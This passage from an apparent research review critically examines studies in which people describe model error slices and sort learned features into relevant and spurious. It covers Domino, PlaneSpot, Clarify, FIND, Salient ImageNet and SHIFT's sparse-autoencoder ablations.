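The students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 12 slices, all three descriptions differed. These figures overstate agreement, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought so. Of the 48 pairs that at least one annotator accepted, both accepted only 26. If both had needed to accept a pair, at most 8 slices could have counted as unanimous.

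Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, students could name several groups and wrote descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study required a single group, so two students who saw the same mixed slice could describe different groups in it and both be right. Different descriptions can also come from the same underlying fault. *HiBug2* (2025), which defines slices by combinations of tags such as an object's colour and pose, found that repairing one slice also improved accuracy on slices that shared some of its tags.

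Johnson and colleagues' most important result is that the coherence of a Domino or PlaneSpot slice did not predict whether the student's description of it was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06). They measured coherence by how many of the 20 images fitted the description. When at least 15 fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for those two algorithms. Earlier researchers had often taken a coherent slice as a sign that the algorithm had found a real fault.

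The test used only about 85 descriptions, so it can't exclude a weak relationship. The data are compatible with a correlation between roughly −0.15 and 0.27. Even at the top of that range, coherence would be a poor guide for a reviewer deciding whether to trust a description. PlaneSpot's slices looked as coherent as Domino's, and the students found them about as easy to describe, yet half of the descriptions were wrong.

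### Why a coherent slice can mislead

A slicing algorithm looks for errors, so it can pick out the few failures from a group on which the model usually succeeds. For example, if a model detects the dog in 800 of 1,000 photographs of dogs, the algorithm can return a group drawn only from the 200 failures.

| Invented example | Photographs | Missed | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on sofas | 300 | 30 | 90% | −10 points |
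| Dogs in snow | 50 | 30 | 40% | 40 points |
| All other dogs | 650 | 140 | 78% | 2 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | |

The algorithm returns two slices, each containing 20 dogs that the model missed. In the first, all 20 dogs are on sofas. The model does better on sofas than elsewhere, but the slice is so coherent that a reviewer will confidently write that the model fails on dogs on sofas. In the second, 12 dogs are in snow and the other 8 have nothing obvious in common. The description "dogs in snow" fits only those 12 images, but the model does fail on dogs in snow.

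The reviewer who writes "dogs on sofas" describes the pictures accurately, but is wrong to infer from them how the model behaves on pictures outside the slice, which include 270 dogs on sofas that the model detected. Plumb and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2022 with a similar example. If a model is right about 90% of the photographs of zebras with people, an algorithm that returns only the other 10% makes the model look as though it always fails on such photographs.

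Domino's γ affects how likely this is. With γ = 0, the 300 sofa photographs would probably form one group with 90% accuracy, and Domino would not rank it near the top. With a high γ, Domino can put the 30 misses in a group of their own. Johnson and colleagues used Domino's default, γ = 10. A lower γ would make the groups more representative, but they would contain fewer of the errors that the algorithm is meant to find.

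A slice can also lead to a description that is too narrow. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on zebras in general and an algorithm that returns only zebras with people. The description "zebras with people" would pass the 20-point test, but a developer who responded by collecting more photographs of zebras with people would leave much of the fault uncorrected.

Even a correct description does not show whether a shortcut caused the errors. The model might miss dogs in snow because it relies on grass, or because white dogs are hard to see against a white background. The students only had to say where the model failed, not whether the feature they named was relevant to the task. If a shortcut is responsible, the slice will often contain images that lack it, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

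### Listing, auditing and clustering in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of finding groups of patients on whom a model does badly. In its study of chest X-rays, a radiologist was able to describe the groups of errors that a slicing algorithm returned.

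The first was to list the groups in advance, which means anticipating them. A radiologist divided hip fractures by location and appearance, and the researchers measured how many of each kind an existing model detected. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. The researchers also used listed groups to examine a model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal, scoring it by the chance that it would rank a random abnormal image above a random normal one. The score was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Listing can reveal quite subtle weaknesses, but only in groups that somebody thought to list.

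The second method was to look through the model's errors. The model had learned to detect 14 conditions from 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist examined its errors on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it is a sign of treatment, not of the collapse itself. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall score of 0.87 hid this weakness because four fifths of the cases had a drain.

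In this case, a domain expert recognized an unplanted shortcut from the model's errors, without help from an algorithm. The case doesn't show how often experts succeed. The paper doesn't record what the radiologist expected before looking, and nobody can count the patterns he overlooked. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that auditors are especially likely to miss rare but dangerous groups.

The third method was clustering. The researchers applied k-means to the model's internal representation of the images in each class, then picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Anyone who compared the two clusters side by side would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. But the researchers already knew about the drains, so they did not test whether a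 blinded radiologist would have named them.

On their own, the clusters of limb X-rays would have given a reviewer little reason to suspect degenerative disease or metal hardware. Degenerative disease, the weakness that listing had exposed, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Metal hardware made up 29% and 26%, respectively.

More recent medical work has also automated the description. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that subgroup discovery exposed larger performance gaps in medical images than the usual demographic categories did. It describes each group with a profile of the patient and image data already on file. Such a profile removes the disagreement between human readers, but it can only include what a hospital has recorded, and few hospitals would record the presence of the metal token that technicians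 lay on the patient. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically do not always match the data most readily available to developers.

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to check domain experts' descriptions of slices against new data, although a medical journal may have published such a study. The nearest is *VISLIX* (2025), in which six machine-learning experts from the driver-assistance industry, with an average of almost seven years in the field, used a slicing tool. Each had a ten-minute tutorial, spent half an hour examining object detectors while thinking aloud, and then filled in a questionnaire. These methods are good for learning how experts use a tool, but they don't measure how often the experts' descriptions are correct. In *GH-ESD* (2025), experts annotated the benchmark used to score the algorithm, so their judgments were treated as the right answers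 and not tested.

Johnson and colleagues expect that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices differently from computer-science students, because they know their data better. That knowledge could help a radiologist notice a missing drain. But it wouldn't show how the model performs on images outside the slice, so an expert could make the mistake about the sofas just as easily.

### Non-experts who describe errors and see a score

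*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows the model's successes as well as its errors. It displays images from one class, with those the model got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." CLIP then divides the images by whether they match the phrase, and the tool scores from 0 to 1 how well this division separates errors from correct answers. The user can revise the phrase and try again.

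The tool then uses the phrase to split the training images of that class into two parts, and retrains the model's last layer to minimize the larger of the average losses on the two parts. A model that relied on the feature would do badly on one part, so this retraining discourages reliance on it.

The reviewers were 26 non-experts recruited online, who spent under three minutes per dataset on average. The two datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the model had to recognize blond hair, and gender was the known shortcut. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, such as landbirds over water.

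| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Retraining on a participant's best phrase, average | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Retraining on a participant's best phrase, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Training with the shortcut labelled on the training images (Group DRO) | 81.3% | 89.2% |

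On average, the phrases improved worst-group accuracy a lot on CelebA and somewhat on Waterbirds. But accuracy over all Waterbirds images fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The best participants roughly matched a method that requires far more labelling.

These results overstate what a user could achieve with an unknown shortcut. Most participants wrote several phrases, and the averages include only the phrase that gave each person the highest worst-group accuracy. A user facing an unknown shortcut could not calculate worst-group accuracy because they would not know the groups.

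A better model also doesn't prove that the participant recognized the shortcut. For CelebA, the paper lists the 26 phrases that worked best after retraining, and only four mention men. Others include "smiles", "glasses" and "white backgrounds". The results varied so little between participants (the standard deviation was 3.1 points) that even these phrases must have beaten ordinary training with balanced classes. They may have helped because they occur more often with one gender. Retraining can therefore succeed even when the description is wrong, so worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of the reading step.

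The phrases participants wrote are better evidence. Many wrote "water", "forest" or "trees" for Waterbirds and "men" or "short hair" for CelebA. They also noticed that the model often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which the researchers had not known. That discovery is useful, but shades of blond are part of what the label describes, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. Other participants wrote phrases that were too general to use or only described the class. Some found only very conspicuous features, such as a large object in the picture.

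Lee and colleagues also used the tool on ImageNet and listed 31 spurious features that they believed nobody had reported before. In one case, the model recognized sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. They then checked the 31 features on a separately collected set of images and found that the model still generally did worse on the groups they had described. Checks of this kind, which Johnson and colleagues recommend, confirm where a model fails but don't establish that every listed feature is spurious. For the briard, a long-haired breed of dog, the listed feature is "shaggy dog", which looks more like a core feature. Retraining on the 31 descriptions raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

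### Counter-examples and immediate tests

Johnson and colleagues propose two remedies for misleading slices. A tool could let reviewers test a description as soon as they write it, and it could show *counter-examples*, which are images that fit the description but the model got right. Existing tools tend to retrieve more images like the ones that suggested the description, which may reinforce a mistaken belief. Several students in the study asked for something similar to these remedies, including one who wanted to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

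In the invented example, either remedy would work well. A reviewer who saw 15 random photographs of dogs on sofas would usually find that the model had detected 13 or 14 of them. The chance that a sample this small would wrongly show a gap of more than 20 points is about 3 in 10,000. For dogs in snow, 15 photographs would correctly show such a gap about nine times in ten. So 15 photographs are enough, provided that the reviewer can get a fair sample of matching images. Getting a fair sample is the difficult part, since Johnson and colleagues' own estimates ranged from 37% to 68% correct depending on how they retrieved the images.

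They did not test either remedy. *Clarify* includes a version of both, since it shows successes beside failures and scores each phrase immediately. Phrases that name the real shortcut do seem to score higher. Of the 19 phrases that the paper lists as participants' highest-scoring for CelebA, 9 were simply "men" or "males", a much larger share than among the phrases that worked best after retraining. But no group of participants used the tool without the score or without the successes, so the study doesn't show how much either feature helped.

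*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) compares two versions of an interactive tool for finding faults in vision models, one that suggests new tests as people work and one that doesn't. Forty people with graduate-level training used both versions on strong models and found testing significantly easier with the suggestions. But a rating of ease is weak evidence that a tool leads people to correct descriptions, because Johnson and colleagues' students also found PlaneSpot's slices easy to describe and were wrong about half of them.

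Immediate testing also depends on a second model that can recognize whatever the reviewer describes. Lee and colleagues warn that CLIP has limited coverage of specialized fields such as medical imaging. It may also handle negation badly because, as Johnson and colleagues note, it treats a phrase much like an unordered collection of words. A radiologist who typed "no chest drain" might therefore get X-rays with chest drains.

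## Non-experts sorting learned features into relevant and irrelevant

A slice shows where a model fails, but the reviewer must work out why. With other methods, reviewers see the model's internal features and judge whether each one is relevant to the task. Common knowledge is enough to judge this when the task is telling nurses from surgeons or naming an animal in a photograph, so researchers have often hired crowd workers as reviewers.

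### Word clouds for text classifiers

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) trained small text classifiers, each with 30 internal features that responded to phrases of two to four words. It drew a word cloud for each feature from the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for stronger activation. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at each cloud and said which class it suited, if any.

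The model's weights show which class each feature supports, so the workers did not have to infer how the model used it. The researchers disabled a feature if most workers chose a different class or neither class, then retrained the final layer on the original data. SHIFT later applied the same idea to SAE features.

A preliminary experiment tested whether the workers' answers were informative. The researchers ranked the features of a restaurant-review classifier by how well the answers matched the model's use of them, then disabled ten at a time. Macro F1, a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.73 to 0.68 without the ten highest-ranked features and to 0.71 without the middle ten. It rose to 0.74 without the ten lowest-ranked features, but that gain is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

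The ranking failed for another type of network. Disabling the ten best-rated features barely changed performance (0.799 to 0.798), while disabling the middle ten reduced it more (to 0.785). The researchers suspect that the word clouds misrepresented what those features responded to. If so, the workers were judging from misleading information, and more care would not have helped.

The main experiments began with two gender-biased datasets, one of biographies of surgeons and nurses and the other of abusive and harmless messages. The bias measures below take the error rates for texts about men and for texts about women, and add up how far each is from the overall rate. If the overall rate lies between the two, the total is the gap between them.

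| | Features disabled, of 30 | Macro F1 | False-positive bias | False-negative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| After the workers' verdicts | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| After one annotator's stricter verdicts | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| After the workers' verdicts | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
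| After one annotator's stricter verdicts | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The workers' verdicts removed much of the bias for the biographies with little loss of performance, but made it worse for the abusive messages. These workers weren't blinded, since they had firm instructions not to treat gender terms as a sign of either class.

The warning did not help with features that combined a core and a spurious property. Some clouds contained phrases like "she supervises nursing students". Most workers reasonably assigned such a cloud to "nurse", so the feature stayed in the model and still responded to "she". The single annotator disabled every feature whose prominent phrases included a gender term, even if those phrases also described the job. On the abusive messages, this rule also removed features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". It reduced the bias but lowered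 macro F1 by 4 points.

The workers' verdicts increased the bias, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had not expected. This may have happened because disabling the plainly irrelevant features made the retrained model rely more on the mixed ones, but they did not test this explanation.

Two further experiments tested classifiers on texts from a different source. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, as in the LIME study, and also relied partly on names such as Keith and Schneider. On average, 14.3 features were disabled based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on websites about religion. The workers were asked only which class each word cloud suited, so this result is better evidence that people can recognize a shortcut without a hint.

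The other classifier judged whether clothing reviews were positive. Workers rejected six of its features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in reviews by pleased parents. Few people would have predicted that shortcut. Removing the six features only raised macro F1 on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701. Neither experiment compared the workers' choices with disabling the same number of features at random.

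### Five votes on each ImageNet feature

The crowd study in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) covered 232 ImageNet classes, mostly ones on which models did especially well or badly. For each class, the researchers took the five neurons that contributed most to the model's answer, giving 1,160 features in total. They used a network trained to resist tiny input changes designed to fool it, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret.

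Five workers judged each feature. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps marking the active regions, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the feature. They also saw the name and definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. The workers said whether the feature focused on part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the feature as spurious.

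The workers judged 160 features (14%) to be spurious by majority vote, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth most important neurons than among the top three, so examining more than five features per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

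After their first wording led workers to mark a dog's limbs as spurious, the researchers asked about parts and backgrounds instead, which is easier to answer than a question about relevance. But this means the workers didn't judge relevance themselves. The researchers decided it with a rule that anything outside the object is spurious. The instructions also said, for example, that graffiti is not part of a freight car and a tree branch is not part of a bird, so workers had already seen the answer for some common shortcuts.

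To measure how much an ordinary model relied on each feature, the researchers added noise to the region the feature highlighted and counted the additional errors. Noise on one spurious feature of the class "wok" caused 30 additional errors on 65 images, while noise on one spurious feature of "bullet train" caused only one. Workers judged both features spurious, but only the wok feature is an urgent problem.

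Averaged over all classes, four ordinary models lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. The researchers concluded that the models do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. But the result would look much the same if some verdicts were wrong or if the highlighted regions often covered both the object and its surroundings.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

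A harder test is to show the model only the supposed shortcut. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

Their candidates were combinations of neurons. For class k, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for that class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the class's training images differed most. The model's score for an image x is then a simple sum:

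fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, the second component picked out bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images.

The reviewer saw ten components for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each component, the reviewer saw the five training images with the highest α, heatmaps, and a picture generated by changing a plain grey image to increase α. The reviewer marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object.

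This reviewer was a machine-learning researcher, so the study provides little evidence about crowd workers. The reviewer spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 4.5 seconds per component, and marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious. A second person checked those 337 and rejected 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

The researchers then searched nine million photographs for ones that strongly activated a spurious component but did not show the object. Four different classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and leafy plants as koalas. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found ImageNet classes in which several newer models relied strongly on non-core features for many images. Both results suggest that the shortcuts come mainly from the dataset and are not specific to one network.

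These photographs are good evidence that the reviewer was right about particular features, but they don't show how often. The researchers built test sets for only 100 of the 322 features, with 75 photographs each, and included a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers had already misclassified it.

An image of a bird feeder alone is also a slightly unfair test, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include bird feeders and so no label is correct. Photographs of bees on a feeder are more convincing evidence because "bee" is one of the classes, and the models still labeled them "hummingbird".

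The choice of classes affects how well a model distinguishes a class from its shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues calculated the chance that a model gives a real photograph of the class a higher score than a photograph showing only the shortcut. For one vision transformer, this chance was 0.850 after training on the usual 1,000 classes. It was 0.931 for a version trained on a larger ImageNet, in which bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes.

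The search also showed that the reviewer had described one feature too narrowly. Many of the photographs that strongly activated the "bird feeder" component showed red flowers, which parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate. The reviewer was still right to call the feature irrelevant, since neither flowers nor feeders are part of the bird.

The researchers then removed the positive contribution of every component judged spurious from the model's score. In the network they had reviewed, the chance of ranking the real object above its shortcut rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features. For example, images of the class "puck" often did not show the puck after cropping.

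### Agreement without an answer key

None of these studies had an independent list of which features were truly spurious, so none could count misses and false alarms.

| | *FIND* | *Salient ImageNet* | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers per feature | 10 crowd workers | 5 crowd workers | 1 researcher, and a second for the positives |
| Features reviewed | 30 per classifier | 1,160 | 10,000 |
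| Share called spurious | 20–48% | 14% | 3% |
| Agreement on the verdicts | Not reported | Not reported | 322 of 337 positives |
| Check on the model | Bias and F1 after disabling | Noise in the highlighted region | Photographs of the feature alone |

*Salient ImageNet* reports a second crowd study of the 160 features already judged spurious. Workers compared the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest, out of 65 for each feature, and said whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. For 152 features (95%), most workers said yes. This shows that a feature highlights the same thing in many images, which is useful for building a dataset, but it doesn't measure agreement about whether that thing is spurious.

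The 96% agreement between Neuhaus's two reviewers has a different weakness. The second reviewer saw only the components that the first had marked as spurious, so they could not catch any that the first had missed among the other 9,663. If 1% of those were spurious, the first reviewer would have missed about 97.

Suppose the workers' majority verdicts in *Salient ImageNet* caught 80% of spurious features. If they also mislabeled 10% of core features as spurious, only about 50 of the 160 features labeled spurious would truly be spurious. If they mislabeled 2%, about 140 would be. The published counts fit both cases equally well. The rarity of spurious features could also have changed how readily the workers called a feature spurious, as the prevalence experiments suggest, but nobody has tested that with these features.

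More voters help only if they make different mistakes. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. But the workers who marked a dog's limbs as irrelevant were following the same misleading instruction, so adding a hundred more workers would probably not have changed the verdict.

The earlier ImageNet project missed some spurious features that Neuhaus's project found, though the workers reviewing the features were not necessarily at fault. The earlier project reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Neuhaus's test set. One of these was hummingbirds, for which the earlier method's five neurons all highlighted similar images and none highlighted the feeder, so the workers never had the chance to recognize it. Koalas and freight cars were also among the 46, even though the instructions to workers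 had mentioned graffiti on freight cars.

When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the earlier project's network, they found more varied candidates and more spurious features, even under that project's looser criteria. This suggests that much of the difference came from which candidates each method displayed. Reviewers may need almost no expertise to recognize an obvious shortcut such as a bird feeder, but they can only flag it if the method shows it to them.

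### Habitats and companions

Eucalyptus leaves are not part of a koala, so they are spurious by definition under the question in *Salient ImageNet*. As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, whether they should count as spurious depends on what the model is for. A program that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably use the leaves to recognize a half-hidden koala. In a survey with automatic cameras in a eucalyptus forest, relying on the leaves would make the program report koalas in pictures without any.

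Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of harm allows for some of this. They point out that people also rely on context, and they object only when context alone decides the answer. Even so, some cases on their list are debatable. For example, they count a storefront as spurious for "bookshop", although most bookshops have one. A storefront is a good way to tell a bookshop from a library, though not from a bakery.

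Other classes are hard to define without the objects that appear with them. In the *Salient ImageNet* data that *DEXTER* reused, all five of the most active features for "dog sled" are labeled "spurious". Under the rule about parts and separate objects, a dog pulling the sled would be spurious, even though a dog sled is by definition pulled by dogs. A worker could answer the question correctly and still give a label that a developer would reject.

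Some recent methods avoid disagreement between reviewers by replacing them with a fixed rule. *Corner Cases* (2025) treats everything inside the box drawn around an object as core and everything outside it as background. This rule is consistent, but it would count a feeder as core whenever the box around a hummingbird included it.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, call a feature spurious if the model gives it a large weight but it seldom appears with the class. Their method again identified graffiti as spurious for freight cars and bird feeders as spurious for hummingbirds, without asking anyone to judge the features. But it labels a feature "causal" if it has a large weight and often appears with the class. If nearly every photograph of a koala included eucalyptus, the method could label the leaves causal and miss the shortcut. The researchers combined images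 from three datasets to reduce this risk.

### Later uses of the labels

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had new reviewers or a vision-language model judge the same ImageNet features again and reported how often they agreed with the original verdicts. Researchers have mostly used the old verdicts as reference answers. *LINE* (2026), which generates descriptions of neurons, follows *DEXTER* in comparing its output with classes that *Salient ImageNet* labelled as mainly core or heavily spurious. A good match shows that the new descriptions agree with the old verdicts, including any mistakes in them.

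The same circularity affects attempts to reduce models' reliance on spurious features. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that its best combination of training methods raised accuracy based on core features by 11.8 points. But the measurement used the dataset's own division into core and spurious regions, so it could not reveal an error in that division.

*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) argues that human verdicts are expensive and subjective, and that people condemn features that appear with a class only by chance. In its comparison, classifiers performed as well or better when an automatic method, rather than people, chose which features to remove. But the comparison measured classifier performance, so it does not show that the human list contained more false alarms.

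Human and machine judgements have been easier to compare on the narrower question of whether a picture contains a given cue. In *SpurLens* (2025), people agreed with an automatic detector about 89% of the time on ImageNet photographs. However, two people, or a person and a machine, can agree that a photograph contains a feeder and still disagree about whether the feeder is spurious.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge relevance. For each feature, the model labels the change in each of several altered images as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the feature takes the majority label. This resembles the earlier crowd votes, except that every vote comes from the same model, so if it misinterprets the task, the error is likely to affect all the votes.

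## Marking sparse-autoencoder features for removal

Many of the word clouds in the *FIND* study combined a core property with a spurious one, so any judgement of the whole feature was bound to be partly wrong. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many more features, most of them narrower. In SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, a person inspects these features one at a time and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. In their experiment on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses, accuracy on the worst group rose from 24% to 89%. The repair clearly worked, but it is much harder to tell how much human judgement contributed to it.

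### From biographies to a list of features

The researchers used two language models, the very small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the words in each biography, then trained a linear classifier on the averages. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, and tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

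For Pythia, they chose the layer that worked best on biographies like those in the training set. For Gemma, many layers did equally well by that standard, so they used the balanced set to choose the layer whose classifier generalized worst. This left the most room for improvement, but it also made Gemma's starting score worse than a typical user would see.

SHIFT then works as follows.

1. *Rank.* Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's answers, and list the features above a threshold.
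2. *Judge.* Read each listed feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. *Ablate.* Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. *Retrain*, if necessary. Train the linear classifier again on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model.

The ranking depends on a quantity called the indirect effect. Let C(y | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x, and let m(x) = −log C(y | x) be its loss. The indirect effect of a feature with activation a is the change in loss when the feature is set to zero:

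IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Suppose the classifier gives a female nurse a 90% probability of being a nurse, but only 60% when a feature for female pronouns is set to zero. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's indirect effect is about 0.4. A positive effect means the feature helped the classifier predict the label.

Pythia's SAEs have more than half a million features, and calculating the effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for each one. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each feature:

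IE ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

One calculation gives the gradient for every feature. But ablation is a large change, and the gradient underestimated its effect in the model's earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They added up each feature's effects over the words of a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the features with large effects in either direction. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

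The ranking therefore largely completes the reliance step before anyone looks at a feature. It can't show whether a feature is relevant, because "she" and "RN" (registered nurse) both point to the right answer in the training biographies. Features for either can rank highly, so the reviewer has to tell them apart.

To interpret a feature, the reviewer used Neuronpedia, a website that shows which passages activate the feature most strongly and which words it makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers ablated one feature that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept another that responded to nursing terms. Many of the other features detected gendered pronouns or names.

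The researchers left some of Gemma's features in the model without judging them. These features were active mainly on the marker that opens every text, and nobody could interpret them, although they can have large effects on the output.

### What the ablation achieved

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features irrelevant, and 43 of Gemma's 46. All the results below are for the balanced set. The "gender" columns show how often the classifier's answer would be right if it were predicting gender instead of profession, so about 50% is ideal.

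| | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 18.2% | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Random features ablated | 24.4% | 18.0% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 50.0% | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 89.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
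| Feature skyline | 62.9% | 56.7% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced biographies, which SHIFT is supposed to do without. After retraining, SHIFT came within three points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and almost matched it on Gemma.

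Despite Gemma's 50.0% before retraining, the ablation had already removed most of the gender bias. Because the four groups are equal in size, the profession and gender figures together give the classifier's accuracy on people who fitted the stereotype and people who didn't. Originally, it was right about nearly all male professors and female nurses but only about 36% of female professors and male nurses. After the ablation, those figures were about 78% and 75%, so the remaining errors had little to do with gender. The classifier had probably started to favour one profession, which retraining could easily correct.

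Retraining on biased biographies would normally bring the shortcut back, but it didn't here, presumably because the ablation had removed most of what the classifier could use to detect gender. However, SHIFT can only remove what the SAEs capture. Pythia's SAEs leave 1% to 17% of the variation in activations unexplained, depending on the part of the model, and SHIFT keeps this remainder. Reviewers wouldn't see a shortcut carried mainly by the remainder, and it would survive.

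### How much did the verdicts contribute?

The reviewers were not blinded. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, after choosing gender as the shortcut and building the training set around it. They give no measure of agreement between reviewers, and they acknowledge that different annotators might label the same feature differently.

Both lists also contained few features that a reviewer could wrongly mark for removal. Marking every feature for removal without reading any would match 93% of the researchers' verdicts on Gemma's list and 82% on Pythia's.

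The random baseline in the table doesn't address this problem. The researchers ablated the same number of features as before, chosen at random from the SAEs, and the results barely changed. Only about 0.3% of the features in Pythia's SAEs are active on a typical word, so 55 random ones will usually all be at zero already. The baseline therefore shows that the choice of features matters, but not whether the ranking or the human verdicts made the choice a good one.

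The scores confirm that these random features did not come from the ranked list. Any 55 of Pythia's 67 listed features must include at least 43 of the 55 that the researchers marked for removal. Ablating that many is very unlikely to have left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%.

A better baseline would be to ablate the whole list and then retrain, which would show what the ranking can achieve by itself. For Gemma, this would differ from the researchers' selection by only three features. Another baseline would be to ablate 55 of Pythia's 67 features at random. On average, this would remove about 10 of the 12 features the researchers kept and leave in place about 10 of the 55 they marked for removal. If the classifier still recovered after retraining, the researchers' judgments would have added little. Neither baseline appears in the paper or its appendices.

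The verdicts may well have mattered, because the researchers kept some features that a profession classifier needs, such as those for nursing and academic work. But even if these had been removed, retraining might have let the classifier use the same information from features too weak to make the list.

The *feature skyline* is the closest test of the reviewers' choices. It ablates the same number of listed features, but uses the balanced set instead of a reviewer's judgment to select those that contribute most to detecting gender. On Pythia, the human selection matched the skyline's profession accuracy and came within 0.3 points of its gender accuracy. Marks and colleagues conclude that the features chosen in SHIFT were the best ones to remove, or nearly so.

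That conclusion gives the reviewers too much credit. The two selections had to share at least 43 of their 55 features on Pythia and at least 40 of 43 on Gemma, so similar results are unsurprising. SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead over the skyline on Pythia's worst group is also weak evidence that people outperformed the answer key, because the columns may come from different samples. The skyline's worst-group score is given as 62.9%, but with four equal groups, its other scores imply at least 68%.

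### Describing the task instead of the shortcut

The concept bottleneck only requires a person to say what the task is about, without having to predict or recognize a shortcut. Marks and colleagues wrote down ten words about nursing, such as "triage" and "hospital", and ten about academic life, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how closely the model's representation of each biography resembled its representation of each word, then trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone.

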